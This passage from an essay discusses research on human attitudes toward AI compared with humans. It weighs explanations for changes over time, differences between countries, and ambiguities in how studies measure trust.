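In the most recent studies, people judged AI about as favourably as humans but still felt less positive about it. AI may have improved, people may have become used to it, or researchers may have begun to study different tasks. We can't separate these explanations using the dates alone. Gelbrich and colleagues found a similar improvement for chatbots and algorithms but not for robots, for which studies began only in 2016.

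Country differences are just as hard to explain. Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI in countries with low unemployment, and a stronger aversion to it in countries with high levels of education and internet use. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, suggests in MIT's account that people who fear losing their jobs to AI are less likely to welcome it. But a national unemployment rate is weak evidence of a particular participant's fears, and countries differ in many other ways, a problem that also affects the comparison between Japan and the United States in the one-shot games.

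Finally, studies that measure "trust" may not be measuring the same thing. Zhou and colleagues separate stated trust from trusting behaviour, but their definition of trusting behaviour covers both taking risks and relying on a partner. To follow a machine's answer to a sum, people need to believe that it can add, but to lend it money they need to believe that it will pay them back. An average gap close to zero could result from people relying on machines more than on humans in the first case and less in the second.
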